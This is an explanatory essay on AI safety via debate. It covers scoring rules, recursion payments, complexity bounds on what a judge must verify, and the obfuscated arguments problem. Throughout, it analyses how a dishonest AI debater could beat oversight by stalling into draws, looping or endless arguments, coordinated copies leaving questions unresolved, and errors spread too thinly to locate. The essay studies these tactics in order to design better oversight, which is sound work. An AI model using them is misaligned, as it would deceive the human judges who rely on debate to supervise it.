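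The grounded extension then contains exactly the claims she could build up from confirmed leaves. The loop about 8 − 5 has two claims and two objections. Something attacks each of the four, so the first round accepts nothing and the process stops.

Scoring from the leaves also lets a judge who runs out of time keep the claims she has accepted, as long as she counts only support. Reading more of the graph could add to those claims but never remove any. If she also allows counterarguments, like those about the depot, one she hasn't read could overturn a claim she has accepted.

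## Which scoring rules stop unsupported chains from winning a debate?

A judge who builds up from the leaves gives a circular argument no credit. But a debater with no better argument can still gain from using one if time runs out before anyone reaches a leaf and the debate ends in a draw. The scoring rules therefore have to ensure that debaters gain nothing by prolonging a debate with unsupported claims.

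The rules in *Writeup* don't penalize unsupported chains. In each round, both debaters back their positions with two to four claims and may object to the other side's claims. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it, and one of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round. The judge decides the whole debate based on the last round. The researchers hadn't settled who should choose the objection, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater choose.

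*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem with randomly selecting which debater chooses the next question. A dishonest debater can return to the same question whenever it gets the choice, so the debate may never reach a claim the judge understands. Barnes and Christiano propose deducting points from a debater's score for making the choice.

### Paying to go deeper

At the end of each round, each debater states whether it will give up a small part of its score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, it gives up that part of its score and chooses which claim to open next. If both will, one of them is picked at random to choose the claim. The score given up is called a *recursion payment* because opening a claim starts the same kind of debate again one level down.

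A commenter on *AI safety via market making* proposed the same payments to fix circular arguments. The commenter added that the judge trusts a claim only if both debaters accept it, and that a debater loses if it keeps paying to open claims that don't resolve before the depth limit.

The first detail, default distrust, matters as much as the payment. In the trials that *Writeup* describes, the judge assumed an argument was correct unless the opponent could show a flaw in it. Under default distrust, the opponent only has to disagree. If one debater says the eight numbers sum to 110 and the other says 120, the judge believes neither until somebody pays to defend an answer. The honest debater can pay for three levels of halving and reach a single entry on the list, which the judge can read. The dishonest one can pay to claim that the last four numbers sum to 67, and pay again to support that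 by claiming that the whole list sums to 120, but it gets no closer to a single entry.

The judge still has to take the debaters' agreement as a sign of truth. If they are two copies of one model, they may share a mistake, and she would accept it with no penalty to either of them.

On AXRP, Barnes said she hoped for arguments for why a rule excludes a whole class of strategies, not just rules that people had tried and failed to break. Recursion payments come fairly close to this, because they make looping a losing strategy even if the judge doesn't recognize the loop.

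### An illustration

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, each level carries a penalty of 0.1, and the limit is five levels. These numbers are illustrative, because Barnes and Christiano specify only a small penalty.

| What happens | Score of the debater making the claim | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|
| It pays to defend an honest claim of depth three | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | −1 |
| It pays to defend a circular claim up to the limit | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 1 |
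| Nobody pays, and the judge trusts neither answer | 0 | 0 |
| It pays to defend an honest claim of depth eight up to the limit | −1 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 1 |

A debater with a short honest argument scores best by making it and accepting the penalty, while one with a circular argument scores best by staying silent and getting 0. Paraphrasing doesn't help the circular argument, because the debater loses another 0.1 for each rewording. Making the loop longer than the debate would stop an opponent from pointing out a repeated claim, but it doesn't help either.

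The last row of the table shows the rule's drawback. After five levels, the judge has seen five sound steps and no leaf, whether the argument is circular or would have ended three levels later, so she can't penalize one without penalizing the other. An honest debater who knows that its argument has depth eight will therefore not defend it, and the true answer scores no higher than any other undefended answer.

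A debater who is unsure of the depth faces a gamble. If its argument ends at the fifth level, it earns 0.5, and if not, it earns −1.5. With probability p of ending in time, paying for all five levels is worth

0.5p − 1.5(1 − p) = 2p − 1.5,

which is more than 0 only if p is above 75%. The same figure applies to a dishonest debater who hopes the judge will accept a false leaf at the fifth level. The rule discourages long shots, honest or not.

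Raising the depth limit would allow deeper arguments, but the penalty per level would have to shrink. At 0.1 per level, the defender of a claim of depth ten scores nothing even after winning. An argument that repeatedly halves a list of about a million numbers takes 20 levels, so it is worth defending only if the penalty is less than 0.05 per level.

### When both debaters pay

In the table, two thirds of the circular debater's penalty comes from losing at the limit and a third comes from the payments. The payments matter more when both debaters want to continue, which is the case Barnes and Christiano had in mind.

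Suppose the honest debater needs three levels to reach a leaf. In every round, the dishonest debater offers to take a score penalty so that it can reopen a question that leads nowhere. A coin toss decides who chooses the question each round, and we can assume that a wasted round leaves the honest debater's progress intact. With no depth limit, the honest debater gets its third choice after six rounds on average. By then the dishonest debater has taken penalties for three wasted rounds, and it still loses. Its average score is −1.3, compared with −1 if it had not reopened the question.

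With a limit of five levels, however, the honest debater gets three choices only half the time. In the other half, the debate reaches the limit after both sides have had points deducted, and the proposal doesn't specify who loses. If the judge calls it a draw, the dishonest debater can expect about −0.73. That is better than the −1 it would get by letting the honest argument finish, so the depth limit that stops endless chains also gives it a reason to stall.

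A limit of nine levels would give the honest debater its three choices about 91% of the time. A larger penalty per level would also discourage wasted rounds, but it would discourage deep honest arguments too. At 0.25 per level, the penalty for defending a claim of depth five would be 1.25, which is more than the reward for winning.

### Who pays to expose a loop?

In the thread on *AI safety via market making*, someone objected that the scoring would penalize the wrong debater. To show the judge that an argument is circular, the honest debater would have to open one claim after another until the first reappeared. With a four-step loop, the honest debater would lose 0.4 under the numbers above, and the debater who built the loop would lose nothing.

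The reply was that the honest debater doesn't need to expose the loop, because it can give a different answer and decline to pay. If the dishonest debater doesn't pay either, the judge sees two competing answers and won't trust the dishonest one. If it does pay, it never reaches a claim the judge can check, and it loses.

The objector then asked how the judge should decide if the players disagree and neither pays, which looked like a stalemate. The proposer answered that the judge should ignore any claim with only circular support, and that an honest debater with a good argument will pay to give it. A later comment extended this rule to endless arguments, so that an answer supported only by an infinite tree would lose to one with a finite tree and draw with one that has no support. The defense of 2 + 2 = 5 would therefore lose to the rival two-step argument.

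This deals with the objection whenever one side can reach a leaf in time. When neither can, the debate still ends in a stalemate, and training gets no signal about which answer was right. The human at least knows that nobody has defended the answer, which she wouldn't know if she trusted every unchallenged claim.

*Writeup* had listed forced draws among its concerns, because a dishonest debater might delay or confuse matters to get one. Payments penalize delay by a debater who would otherwise draw, but they don't help any debater win a question that has no short argument.

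### Scores that don't cancel out

Most versions of debate are zero-sum, but this one isn't, because the payments go to neither side. In the first row of the table, the two scores add up to −0.3.

This could matter if the debaters are copies of one model and each is equally likely to be given the honest side. On questions with three-level arguments, each copy averages (0.7 − 1)/2, or −0.15, per debate. Both would average 0 if neither ever gave up points to get a question resolved. A debater who cares only about the current debate still prefers to give up the points when it can win, but copies that could coordinate across many debates would score higher by leaving every question unresolved.

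*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes Vojtech Kovarik's warning that debaters tend to have a reason to protect their combined score when one side's gain isn't exactly the other's loss. In his example, a debater notices a fatal flaw in the opponent's proposal, but the flaw is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but carry a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater should point it out if confusion leads to a draw, but keep quiet if the rules make both sides lose when the judge is confused.

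Giving the deducted points to the opponent would restore the balance, but it would also give a dishonest debater a reason to dispute every true claim, even with no hope of winning. If it made the honest side defend three levels, it would finish on −0.7 instead of −1.

### A harsher penalty for defeat

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski deliberately moved further from strict opposition between the players. He proposed scoring each argument as it is made instead of judging the debate at the end. His rule uses *defeaters*, counterarguments that convince the judge that an earlier argument fails. After each turn, the judge assesses the new argument on the assumption that nobody will defeat it. A player gains 1 point for a convincing defeater, and the player whose argument it defeats loses 2. A player who concedes or fails to convince the judge scores 0.

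In his example, a person finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that she may soon have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests taking donuts to work instead. This convinces her, so the donuts' advocate gains 1 and the kitten's advocate loses 2. The kitten's advocate replies that her friend Sally would take the kitten, and that her colleagues are too health-conscious to eat many donuts. This convinces her too, so the kitten's advocate gains 1 and the donuts' advocate loses 2. The donuts' advocate then concedes, and both systems finish with −1.

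Demski's rule keeps a cumulative score, so past lies don't affect what the next argument is worth, and each new lie puts another 2 points at risk. With a single verdict at the end, a player who is already losing risks nothing more by attacking everything its honest opponent says.

The penalty is 2 because of a last-word problem. Suppose a player has just lost points to an honest objection, and the only reply it can think of is a false one that would convince the judge for the moment. After each turn, the debate ends with probability p. The false reply earns 1 immediately. With probability 1 − p the debate continues, and the honest opponent defeats the reply. If a defeat costs 1 point, the reply is worth on average

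1 − (1 − p) = p.

This is always more than the 0 points for conceding, so the player should lie and hope to get the last word. If a defeat costs 2 points, the reply is worth

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is negative as long as p is below one half. With a 10% chance of ending after each turn, lying is worth 0.1 under the milder penalty and −0.8 under the harsher one.

Demski saw another advantage in his rule. In ordinary debate, one player usually has to defend the worse answer, so developers can't punish a model for deceptive reasoning without stopping that player from taking part. Under his rule, both players can be honest, and a player with nothing true to add concedes. If researchers had tools to detect deception inside a model, they could penalize it without disrupting the game.

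Demski was less sure that training would find this honest outcome. If false defeaters are always available, a player can gain 1 point while the other loses 2, which resembles a repeated prisoner's dilemma. By his rough estimate, incentives favor honesty if lying convincingly is more than twice as hard as refuting a lie with the truth. But lies differ in difficulty, so honesty would be guaranteed in general only if even the easiest lie were twice as hard as the hardest true refutation.

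Honest players would also concede as soon as they could, so a short debate would not mean that something had gone wrong. But short debates would give the models little practice at answering dishonest objections.

### How the penalty protects the first lie

Shah pointed out in the comments that the harsher penalty also falls on honest objections. Suppose the first player opens with a false answer. The second player has an honest defeater worth 1 point, but the first may answer it with a false defeater, which would take 2 points from the second player. If this happens with probability r, the honest defeater is worth 1 − 2r points on average. When r is above one half, the second player does better to concede, and the false answer goes unchallenged.

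With a penalty of 1, the honest objection would be worth 1 − r, which is never negative. So the extra point that deters a lying reply also deters an honest player from challenging the original lie. Demski agreed that this was "really bad", because r would have to be below 50% in every case. He suggested that if most players were already honest, the first player might hold back for fear of a further refutation. When Shah asked what justified that assumption, Demski said he had no reason to think it was sound.

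Demski also accepted that honesty is an equilibrium under the ordinary scoring, which gives a single verdict of 1 or −1, but he thought it a very weak one. If convincing lies are always available, a player who has nothing honest left to say can start a back-and-forth that averages out to a tie, which is no worse for it than conceding. Lying only when one would otherwise have to concede could therefore spread among honest players, especially if they sometimes missed a refutation. Shah replied that the equilibrium is stronger the more often an honest claim has no convincing false defeater.

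In an edit to the essay, Demski conceded that he hadn't given much of an argument for the unequal scoring. He concluded from his exchange with Shah that the claimed benefit needs, at best, "some pretty weird assumptions", and that debate looks doomed under those assumptions anyway. Shah withdrew his claim that Demski's assumptions implied the weak version of factored cognition.

This outcome seems right. The +1/−2 rule solves the last-word problem only if honest refutations hold up. If they do, an honest player in an ordinary debate that runs long enough will get the last word even without the rule.

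### What no scoring rule can do

Honesty is the *only* equilibrium when every argument ends within the length of the debate, as Shah had argued. Shah also claimed that no scoring rule that depends on the judge can make honesty the only equilibrium at the other extreme, where every argument has a defeater, including the honest ones.

His reasoning is informal but hard to fault. Suppose the possible answers are X and Y, X is true, and the players can always talk the judge out of whatever she heard last. For the players, arguments for X and arguments for Y are both moves that earn some points and have a reply, and nothing in the structure of the game marks either answer as true. If there is an equilibrium in which the players argue honestly for X, swapping X and Y gives another in which they argue dishonestly for Y. Changing the points for winning, losing or conceding changes both equilibria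 in the same way.

Shah expected that in this case either the first player would say something and the second would concede, or each player would keep defeating the last statement until the debate stopped, and whoever spoke last would win. Demski's remaining hope, that false defeaters are harder to find during training, therefore depends on the players' limits and grows weaker as the players improve.

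This argument also applies to recursion payments. They work because a leaf is a statement that the opponent can't talk the judge out of. Without such statements, both sides make equal payments. Recursion payments are most useful between Shah's two extremes, when most arguments end quickly but some go on forever. A debater who pursues an endless argument then no longer ties with an honest opponent who has a short one, but can still tie with an opponent whose argument is too deep to defend.

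### Making debaters answer each other

Shah's argument for honesty depends on each debater attacking specific parts of the other's case. In an example from *Writeup*, one debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and the opponent objects that there are eight. The first debater's supporting claims include five primes up to 10, and the opponent objects that there are only four. In the next round, the opponent disputes the claim that two of those primes lie above 5, since 7 is the only one. The judge can check this by looking at the five numbers from 6 to 10. If the opponent had only presented its own count of eight, the judge would have had two separate arguments to compare and no reason to look at those five numbers.

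Default distrust helps stop a debater from winning by defending only the correct parts of a false claim. Suppose a debater says that eight numbers sum to 120, because the first four sum to 53 and the last four to 67. It would prefer to be scored on the 53, which is correct and leads to true leaves. But the opponent can accept the 53 and say that the last four sum to 57. Since the judge then already trusts the 53, the debater gains nothing by defending it and must either defend the 67 or give up.

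If debaters could object only to single premises, they could not challenge a misleading argument whose premises are all true. Barnes and Christiano therefore add a question to every round about which answer is better, given everything both sides have said in that round. A debater who accepts all the premises but not the conclusion can take up that question instead. An honest debater may also know that some premise is false without knowing which one. Later protocols let debaters state probabilities partly for this reason.

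The judge also has to be careful about what she infers from a concession. The rules in *Writeup* told her to assume that she would more likely than not have accepted any objection the other side conceded. The researchers doubted this assumption. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning gains from raising any objection with a better chance than that, so it will raise many weak ones. The honest debater should dispute an objection only if doing so offers better odds than conceding it and carrying on, so it may well concede an objection that is wrong but doesn't matter.

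Forced rebuttal doesn't settle which side's argument the debate examines, which is why Shah suggested exploring both in parallel. This only doubles the number of rounds, from ten to twenty for example, if the debate splits once, at the top, and then follows a single path down each side's argument. If the debate split again in every round, there would be 1,024 paths by the tenth.

Splitting once would also stop a dishonest debater from wasting its opponent's rounds. If each argument has its own limit of five levels, the honest debater can finish its three-level argument whatever the other side does, and the loop uses up only its own levels. But the judge may have to read ten levels instead of five. If she can read only five in total, she can give each side only two, which is too few for the honest argument.

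## How deep must verification go?

A judge who can read only five levels needs to know whether five levels are enough. The answer depends on four quantities that are easy to confuse:

- how deep the argument is, from the top claim to the furthest leaf
- how much the debaters write
- how much of that the judge reads
- how likely her checks are to expose a flaw if there is one

The amount a judge checks can be a poor guide to whether it will catch a false claim. A judge can catch one by reading a few dozen bits of an enormous transcript, but it can also check a thousand leaves of a shallow argument and almost certainly miss the one that is false.

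### Random checks and guided ones

Consider again a tree 20 steps deep in which every claim needs both of its two subclaims. Suppose one of its 2^20, or 1,048,576, leaves is false.

A judge who picks one of the 1,048,576 leaves at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding the false one. If repeats are allowed, the probability that k random checks all miss it is (1 − 1/1,048,576)^k, which falls to one half after about 727,000 checks. If she never checks the same leaf twice, she needs 524,288 checks for an even chance of finding it, which would take about a year of nonstop work at one minute per check.

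An opponent that knows where the flaw is can lead her to it in 20 steps by saying at each step which of the two subclaims is false. The advantage over random checking comes entirely from the opponent's knowledge. If it guessed at every step, it would reach the false leaf with probability 1/2^20, the same as for a single random check.

Random checks work much better when flaws are common. If 1% of the leaves are false, 69 checks give an even chance of finding one and 299 give a 95% chance, however large the tree is. Random auditing is therefore a good way to catch a careless system that makes many mistakes, but not a deceptive one, which may need only one false leaf to get a false conclusion accepted.

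Neither method exposes a loop or an endless chain if the judge checks only single steps. She could check the two steps of the loop about 8 − 5 any number of times, or let an opponent choose which one to check, and find nothing wrong.

### How one path can stand for a huge tree

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to describe what each extra turn in a debate adds. They model the judge as a computer whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the question. Without help, the judge can settle problems in the class P. If one AI system provides an argument to check, the judge can settle NP problems, whose solutions are easy to check even when they are hard to find. If a second system can reply, the judge can settle claims such as "there is a plan that no objection defeats".

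Each further turn lets her settle claims with one more "there is" or "for every". With polynomially many turns, she can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

A 20-turn debate with two options at each turn could go about a million ways. The judge sees only one of them, but it can represent the rest if both debaters always chose their best option.

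The same method can shorten an argument that seems to need a long sequence of steps. Suppose the debaters disagree about the output of a computer whose 100 bits of memory include its place in the program. The computer has 2^100 possible states, about 10^30. If it ran for more steps than that, it would return to an earlier state and then repeat itself forever. So if it stops at all, it stops within 2^100 steps.

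One debater states what the memory contains halfway through the computation. The opponent says which half contains the error, and they split that half in the same way. After 100 rounds, the judge has a single step left to check. This turns a chain of up to 10^30 steps into a tree of depth 100, and the debater has written about 10,000 bits. Irving and colleagues add that this works only for processes without randomness.

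It also requires a halfway point that somebody can describe briefly. In a computation, the contents of the computer's memory provide that description, but in an argument about economic policy, a statement of everything established so far might run to many pages. The chain must also have an end, because otherwise it has no halfway point. The player who defends 2 + 2 = 5 by moving to ever larger numbers never reaches a last step.

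Irving and colleagues call these results "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They take the results as a sign that the human's feedback need not be what limits the system.

### Trusting answers to smaller cases

The critic in the comments on *AI safety via market making* compared that scheme to NP, because the human has to check the adversary's argument herself, with no opponent to narrow it down to one path. In Hubinger's repair, the adversary quotes the predictor's other answers. He argues in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) that market making can then reach R, the class of all yes-or-no problems that some program can settle in finite time.

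The proof assumes that the human can do any polynomial-time calculation and that training has made the models optimal. A scheme reaches a class of problems if the human has a strategy that makes every optimal model answer all of them correctly, whether or not she can confirm the answers.

For a question that a program can settle, her strategy is to accept only two kinds of argument about what the program will answer from its current state:

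- Its next step is to stop and answer yes (or no).
- Its next step leads to a particular new state, and the predictor says that the program will answer yes (or no) from there.

The proof works backwards from the end of the program. When the program is one step from stopping, the human can see what it will output, so the adversary can gain from any wrong prediction. When it is two steps from stopping, the predictor is already right about the next state, so the adversary can again gain from any wrong prediction. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps. Even if the program runs for a trillion steps, the human checks only one step for each question, in a transcript that contains a single argument.

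The program's memory might be too large for the human to read, so Hubinger allows pointers, which are references that she can pass on without reading everything they refer to. Without pointers, his proof reaches EXP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. In that case, she asks about one memory cell after a numbered step, and the answer depends on a few cells one step earlier. The step numbers stay short enough to read, since even 2^100 has only 31 digits. Hubinger's follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP* (2020), uses the same idea to raise his result for HCH without pointers from PSPACE to EXP.

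The critic objected that such an induction presupposes a DAG, and the longer proof still has this problem because it needs every state to be a definite number of steps from the end. Suppose a program alternates between states A and B forever. If the predictor answers "yes" for both states, each answer supports the other, and the adversary has no argument against them that the human will accept. The same is true if it answers "no" for both. The proof avoids this case because a program that decides a problem in R always stops. The human must therefore already know that her program stops, which no general method can determine for every program.

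One commenter thought debate could also reach R if we assume correct answers to all smaller questions. Hubinger replied that his proof derives those answers by induction rather than assuming them. He had tried a similar induction for debate, but it failed because the guarantee covers only trees that the human can judge.

Market making avoids that limit by leaving the lower steps to training. The human never sees them, so the predictor has to be right at every level below the one she checks. One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* objected that a physical machine can't solve problems outside P, so no real model would reach the optimum that the safety arguments describe. Another answered that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows, whereas people have fixed limits. Multiplying a trillion numbers is in P, but no person can do it. This seems right, so a result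 about R is very little help in estimating how deep an argument a particular judge can handle.

### What the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* measures the judge's work directly, using *debate query complexity*. For a yes-or-no function of n input bits, this is the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the input and the transcript together, for the honest debater to be able to force the right verdict against any opponent.

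For a circuit with s gates, the limit was log₂ s + 3 bits, so doubling the number of gates adds only one bit. For a billion gates, the limit was 33 bits. Up to 30 of these identify the gate the opponent disputes, and the other 3 are the values of that gate and its two inputs.

The paper also gives a bound based on depth, using a debate that moves down the circuit one gate at a time. Suppose the circuit consists of AND and OR gates, and the first debater says that the output is 0. At an AND gate with output 0, some input must be 0, so the first debater points to it. At an OR gate, the opponent points to an input that it says is 1. They continue until they reach one of the circuit's input bits, which decides the debate. The judge reads every move and then that bit.

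The two methods give very different results for a circuit with a million gates and a depth of 1,000:

| Method | Bits the debaters write | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Walk down the circuit | 1,000 | 1,001 |
| Write out every gate | About 1,000,000 | 23 |

The circuit has the same depth in both rows. The judge reads far less in the second row because the debaters write far more, so a long transcript can save her time.

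The main theorem is that a judge who reads O(log n) bits, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log n, can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra advice that depends only on the length of the input. The proof starts with an ordinary debate of polynomial length. One debater can also write out the computation the judge would use to decide that debate, and the other can point to a wrong step. If the computation takes n³ gates, the judge reads 3 log₂ n + 3 bits instead of carrying it out herself.

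The other half of the proof counts the bits that the judge might read. If she reads ℓ bits and the value of each bit determines which one she reads next, there are fewer than 2^ℓ bits she could read. When ℓ is 3 log₂ n, this is less than n³, so the debaters can leave out all the other bits and keep the debate to a polynomial length.

The same count gives a lower bound. Suppose every input bit can affect the answer. If the judge would never read some bit, whatever happened in the debate, changing that bit could change the right answer without changing her verdict. So 2^ℓ must be at least n, and she has to read at least log₂ n bits. Letting her make random choices and be wrong up to a third of the time reduces this minimum by at most about three bits.

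For an input of a million bits, log₂ n is about 20. The paper concludes that verification needs "only around 20 queries", however complex the problem is. This is too optimistic as a general figure, because 20 is the lower bound. If the judge's procedure took n³ gates, the upper bound would be 63 queries. That is still very little to read, and nobody has proved that any such problem needs much more than log₂ n. A proof that some problem in NP needs even log₂ n + 6 would imply better lower bounds on circuit size than anyone has proved.

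### A perfect judge and a circuit without loops

These bounds require debaters with unlimited computing power, so that an opponent can always find a wrong gate. They also require a judge who never misreads a bit. If she had an independent 1% chance of misreading each of 33 bits, and any misreading could change the verdict, she could reach the wrong verdict in about 28% of debates. Reading more of the transcript wouldn't help her much, but reading the same 33 bits twice might.

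The main theorem also requires a written procedure for the judge that a debater can carry out step by step, and nobody has one for a human judge. The paper's open problems include judges whose workings the debaters can't see, such as large language models, and debaters with limited computing power.

A more basic assumption is that everyone knows the circuit and that it has no loops. Suppose instead that two gates form a loop, each reversing its input and passing the result to the other. If the first outputs 0, the second outputs 1, which makes the first output 0. The opposite values are also consistent. Engineers use this arrangement to store a bit in computer memory because it keeps whichever value they set.

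In a debate about such a circuit, the first debater could choose either pair of values. Each gate would match its input, so the opponent would have no error to point to. The judge can tell from her 33 bits that the disputed step is sound, but sound steps guarantee a true answer only if the circuit has no loops.

### Judges who make mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) drops the assumption of a perfect judge. In its protocol, a person questions a single AI system about a fixed claim. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails or she runs out of rounds.

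Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that she carries out correctly, and c the lowest chance that she does carry it out correctly. Assuming the worst, that a false claim passes every check she gets wrong, it passes one round with a probability of at most

1 − c(1 − q).

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.9, the bound for one round is 55%. The bounds for separate rounds multiply, so after five such rounds the bound is about 5%. The rounds don't have to be independent, but q and c must hold whatever has happened in the dialogue so far.

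Each round can also reject a true claim. If the AI system gives an adequate response with probability at least a, a true claim survives each round with probability at least a × c, and these factors multiply across rounds too.

Zhang and colleagues apply this to a claim that one table of numbers, C, is the product of two others, A and B. Instead of multiplying the whole tables, the person picks a random column of zeros and ones. She multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with C times the same column. If C is wrong, this test exposes it at least half the time, so q is 0.5. In their example, she has a fixed budget of effort, and wants to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time and a true one at least 90% of the time. Their formulas give:

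| Number of checks | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.9% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 1.7% | 86.6% |

Five is the only number of checks that meets both targets. A sixth would make it less likely that a false claim is accepted, but it would leave less effort for each check and give a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected.

Multiplying the tables in full would be an exact test, but Zhang and colleagues assume that she gets this long calculation right only 93.8% of the time. She could then accept a false claim up to 6.2% of the time, which misses the target. The comparison depends on that assumption. If they halve the mental load they assign to the full multiplication, its error bound falls to 3.4%, and the single check meets both targets. They haven't tested these reliability figures on people, so the example shows only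 that smaller checks can work better.

Their other example also shows the weakness of random auditing. A conference schedule has to satisfy 100 requirements, and the organizer checks one at random in each round. If only one requirement fails, a correct check finds it with probability 1/100. If each check is correct with probability c = 0.9, she needs 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once, without mistakes, would tell her for certain whether the schedule satisfies them.

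She could instead ask about whatever looks suspicious and make a random check only 20% of the time. But her own questions might find nothing, so only the random checks count as evidence, and the number of rounds rises to 1,663. An opponent who knew that one speaker had two overlapping sessions could settle the question in a single check.

The formula also shows why repetition doesn't help against a circular argument. If every step is valid, a false claim passes every correct check of a step, so q is 1. The bound is then 1 − c(1 − 1) = 1, and raising it to the power of the number of repetitions still gives 1.

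### When the argument never ends

A judge can also fail by never reaching a verdict. Gezer (2026), in *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, considers a judge with a fixed amount of memory who reads a debate as the players produce it. If a dishonest player keeps this judge reading forever, that counts as an error under a strong standard but not under a weak one. The strong standard seems better for oversight, since a player who can't win might otherwise have good reason to stall.

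Earlier protocols of this kind could make the error arbitrarily small only under the weak standard. Gezer's protocol does so under the strong standard for every problem in P. Its players simulate a computation whose only memory is its current state and the positions of several heads that read the input.

The first safeguard is a timer. A computation with 10 states and two heads, each with 100 possible positions, can be in only 10 × 100², or 100,000, different situations. If the claim is true, an honest player can establish it within that many steps, so the judge can reject any longer line of play without rejecting a true claim.

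The timer uses two more heads, which makes four. The judge can follow only one of them, so she picks it in secret, and a player who lies about what the heads read doesn't know which lies she will notice. If she misses a lie, the timer may go wrong and the round may never end. As a second safeguard, the honest player can concede such a round, and the judge then picks a head again and starts over. By Gezer's general bound, she catches a lie at least one time in eight, so after 35 rounds the chance that she never catches one is below 1%.

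This kind of timer would be useless for an argument in English, because English has far too many possible claims to count through. The judge would again have to rely on a limit that some sound arguments exceed.

### Letting the opponent search a numbered list

The most efficient way to catch a loop may be to use the method for circuits and add the rank rule. *Debate is efficient with your time* doesn't cover arguments whose structure is unknown, but its method extends to them fairly easily. The first debater writes out the whole argument as a numbered list. Each entry is either a leaf or a claim that rests on two entries with lower numbers. The opponent can then point to a false leaf, a step that doesn't follow, or an entry that cites its own number or a higher one.

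In a list of a billion entries, each entry's number takes 30 bits. If all the steps follow one known rule, the judge reads 30 bits to find the disputed entry, 60 for the numbers of its two supports, and 3 for the values of all three. These 93 bits are enough to expose even a loop a million steps long, because any loop contains at least one link that doesn't lead to a lower-numbered entry.

How deep the judge has to go therefore depends on the flaw and on how the debaters present the argument. If the opponent can find whatever flaw there is, the requirements are:

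| What is wrong | If the judge follows one path | If she has a numbered list |
|---|---|---|
| One false leaf, 20 steps down | 20 steps | That leaf |
| A loop | One full trip round it | One link that doesn't go down |
| An endless chain | No depth is enough | The debater can't finish the list |
| Nothing, but the argument is too deep for her budget | Every step to a leaf, unless halving shortens the path | Only the entry that the opponent disputes |

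The list helps most in the last row, because a sound argument no longer loses just for being deep. But the debater has to write out every claim, which rules out the largest trees, and the opponent has to search all the claims for the wrong one.

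## Can a debate expose an error that neither side can locate?

When an argument is written as a numbered list, the opponent can expose any flaw they can find. But an opponent may know that a conclusion is false without knowing which of the supporting claims is wrong. Barnes and Christiano encountered this difficulty in 2020 when they tested debate with people, and they named it the *obfuscated arguments problem*. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion, containing an error that neither debater can feasibly locate.

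The trials in *Debate update* used physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. Workers recruited online judged poorly, partly because they weren't paying attention. The researchers therefore accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly. These people also had to get at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the debate problems would still be hard for them. Another person, who didn't see the debate, answered questions about what a problem's wording meant.

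Cross-examination was awkward because nobody can save a copy of a person. One solution was to bring in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement and had to answer questions about it. This gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they meant.

The researchers changed the rules whenever they saw a new dishonest tactic, which led to recursion payments and a fixed format that made questions harder to dodge. But they had no fix for obfuscation. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they had been studying.

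The evidence from these trials is a set of worked argument trees rather than a count of wins and losses. A reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws and was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The trials therefore show that people can build such arguments, but not how often a judge would be fooled by them.

### Does this number have factors?

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number with 617 digits. The question is whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself. It does, and an honest debater can show this with a primality test, which can establish that a number has factors without finding them. The test says that RSA-2048 has factors, and the debater defends the test in two steps:

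- A certain lemma is true.
- If the lemma is true, the test is always right when it says that a number has factors.

The dishonest debater says that RSA-2048 has no factors. It picks a number X and argues:

- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

It chooses X so that the two claims seem about equally likely. At least one of them must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which. If it could always tell which range contains a factor, it could find one by halving the range about two thousand times, but nobody has a feasible way to factor a number like this with today's computers.

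The dishonest debater can split each range again, and almost every range it defends contains no factor. The honest debater can only say that there is a small chance of one. But a dishonest critic can make the same kind of objection to the honest argument, claiming to be sure that the proof about the primality test contains a mistake somewhere. The only difference is that checking the dishonest argument turns up an error extremely rarely, while checking the honest one never does.

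Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. The honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Failing to find a mistake would then count in the proof's favor, while failing to find a factor would mean very little. The physics arguments had no such obvious difference in difficulty.

### How to spread an error thinly

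The general recipe starts with a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. The subclaim must also be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater asserts the subclaim, asserts that it implies the answer, and defends both assertions in the same way.

Barnes and Christiano work through a version in formal logic, where "A implies F" is false only if A is true and F is false. Suppose F is the false conclusion and A is a statement with a 50% chance of being true. The debater claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false. It then defends them using two more statements, B and C, each also with a 50% chance of being true:

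- B implies A.
- If B implies A, then A is true.
- C implies that A implies F.
- If C implies that A implies F, then A implies F.

Again, only one claim is false, and which one it is depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| The facts | The only false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false and B is true | The first |
| A is false and B is false | The second |
| A is true and C is true | The third |
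| A is true and C is false | The fourth |

Splitting a claim in two, and then splitting each half again, gives four claims. If exactly one is false and neither side can tell which, each has a 25% chance of being the false one. Every further round of splitting doubles the number of claims and halves this chance. After 20 rounds in total, there are about a million claims and still only one error.

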